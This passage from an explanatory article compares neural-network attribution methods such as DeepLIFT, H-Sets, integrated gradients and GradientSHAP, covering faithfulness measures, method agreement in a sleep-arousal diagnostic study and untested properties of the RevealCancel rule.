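H-Sets beats DeepLIFT in six of the eight rows. DeepLIFT wins on VGG16 and DenseNet121 with ImageNet, but its lead on VGG16 is uncertain because its score there had a standard deviation of 0.073 over five runs. The paper's main text says that H-Sets is the most faithful method on every network, but its main comparison omits DeepLIFT, whose results are in an appendix.

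DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also differ much more here than in the tests by Ancona and colleagues. On ImageNet, DeepLIFT is far ahead on three networks and almost level on the fourth, while integrated gradients is ahead on all four networks on the bird images. These networks are deeper than most of those in the 2018 comparison, and the two methods can differ more in deeper networks. Different references could also explain part of the gap, since the paper's description of DeepLIFT doesn't specify a rule or a reference.

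Mehrotra and colleagues also measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have scores of equal size and 1 if a single pixel has the only nonzero score. DeepLIFT scored between 0.56 and 0.72, and H-Sets between 0.89 and 0.98. A higher Gini index is weak evidence of greater accuracy, because a network may use evidence from all over an image. H-Sets' maps are also sparse by design, since it returns five groups with at most 2,000 features each on ImageNet.

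A third measure in the same paper is close to Sensitivity-n for a single group size. It is the correlation between the average score of random groups of pixels and the change in the logit when those pixels are set to a baseline value. Integrated gradients scored between −0.017 and −0.004 in all eight cases, so its scores predicted almost none of the changes. H-Sets did better but never exceeded 0.251. The paper doesn't give results for DeepLIFT on this measure, so it doesn't show whether the difficulty on Inception V3 in 2018 extends to these networks.

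The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. *DeepFaith* (2025) compares explanation methods on 12 tasks with up to ten measures each and averages their ranks, where lower is better. On three of the tasks, averaging DeepLIFT over several references changed its average rank from 5.8 to 6.9, from 7.8 to 7.3 and from 8.1 to 5.6. On the first of these, where averaging worsened the rank, plain DeepLIFT had the higher faithfulness correlation (0.322 against 0.060), but the averaged version did better on a test that adds pixels to an image in order of importance (0.908 against 0.784).

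*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that researchers define faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. Some remove the top features and look for a large drop in the prediction. Others keep only the top features and check that the prediction stays the same. In the saturated network, removing i₁ doesn't change the output, but keeping only i₁ preserves it in full, so i₁ looks useless by the first definition and sufficient by the second. Some researchers also call an explanation faithful if its scores add up to the change in the output, which DeepLIFT's scores do automatically wherever its rules preserve the sum.

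### When two methods agree

Agreement with another method is easier to measure than faithfulness, but it is weaker evidence. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) used DeepLIFT in a tool for finding arousals, brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of many channels, such as brain activity, breathing and pulse. They compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, which takes gradients at random points between the references and slightly noisy copies of the input, multiplies each gradient by the difference from the reference, and averages the results.

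DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP ranked the channels almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but they agreed much less about when each channel mattered. The correlation between their scores over time was weak for most channels and moderate only for abdominal breathing. It was lowest for pulse, which DeepLIFT ranked second in importance over the whole study. All these comparisons of the two methods come from one randomly chosen arousal, and Kraft and colleagues say that more events would be needed to tell whether the pulse result was a coincidence.

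The two methods may agree partly because both used random noise as the reference and both multiply by the difference from it. A channel whose values are far from the noise could get large scores from both, even if the network barely used it. Replacing a highly ranked channel and running the network again would test directly whether the network relies on it.

The same caution applies to the close match between Rescale and integrated gradients in 2018. *When Explanations Lie* cites a test called ROAR, which removes the pixels a method ranks as important from a dataset and retrains the network on what is left. Integrated gradients scored worse than a random ranking of pixels. This doesn't prove that integrated gradients misdescribed the original network, because the retrained network may have learned to use other evidence. Still, matching integrated gradients is only weak evidence that a method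 is reliable.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties, either of which an explanation can have without the other. "Causal validity" requires that changing a highlighted feature changes the prediction, while "causability" depends on whether an expert finds the explanation useful and medically sensible.

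The sleep study mostly provides evidence of the second kind. Its eight professional scorers rated the plausibility of the explanations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and all said they understood them completely. They also detected arousals about 18% more accurately with the transparent version of the tool than with one that gave no explanations. But the transparent version also showed the model's confidence and decision threshold, so the improvement can't be credited to DeepLIFT alone. One scorer performed poorly while believing that the model had marked 95% of arousals correctly, and Kraft and colleagues take this as a strong sign of misplaced trust.

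### The missing tests of RevealCancel

Almost none of this evidence is known to apply to RevealCancel. Ancona and colleagues excluded it, and the image benchmarks list DeepLIFT without naming a rule. They probably used Rescale, since most current packages offer only that rule. The clearest independent result for RevealCancel on a trained network is Lundberg and Lee's repeat of the digit experiment, which used 20 images.

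The heart attack unit, ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), suggests that a removal test could favor RevealCancel. When both symptoms are present, the output is 0. Removing the chest pain leaves it at 0, but removing the other symptom raises it to 0.9. An attribution that satisfied Sensitivity-1 would therefore give scores of 0 and −0.9. Rescale gives 0 and 0, which doesn't distinguish the symptoms. RevealCancel gives 0.45 and −0.45. Both scores are off by 0.45, but the difference between them is right, so the scores would correlate perfectly with the changes in the output.

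In a large network, the small scores that RevealCancel can give to noise might cancel out this advantage. Ancona and colleagues' digit perceptron would be a good network to test this on, because it contains only dense layers, which the original DeepLIFT code can handle with either rule.
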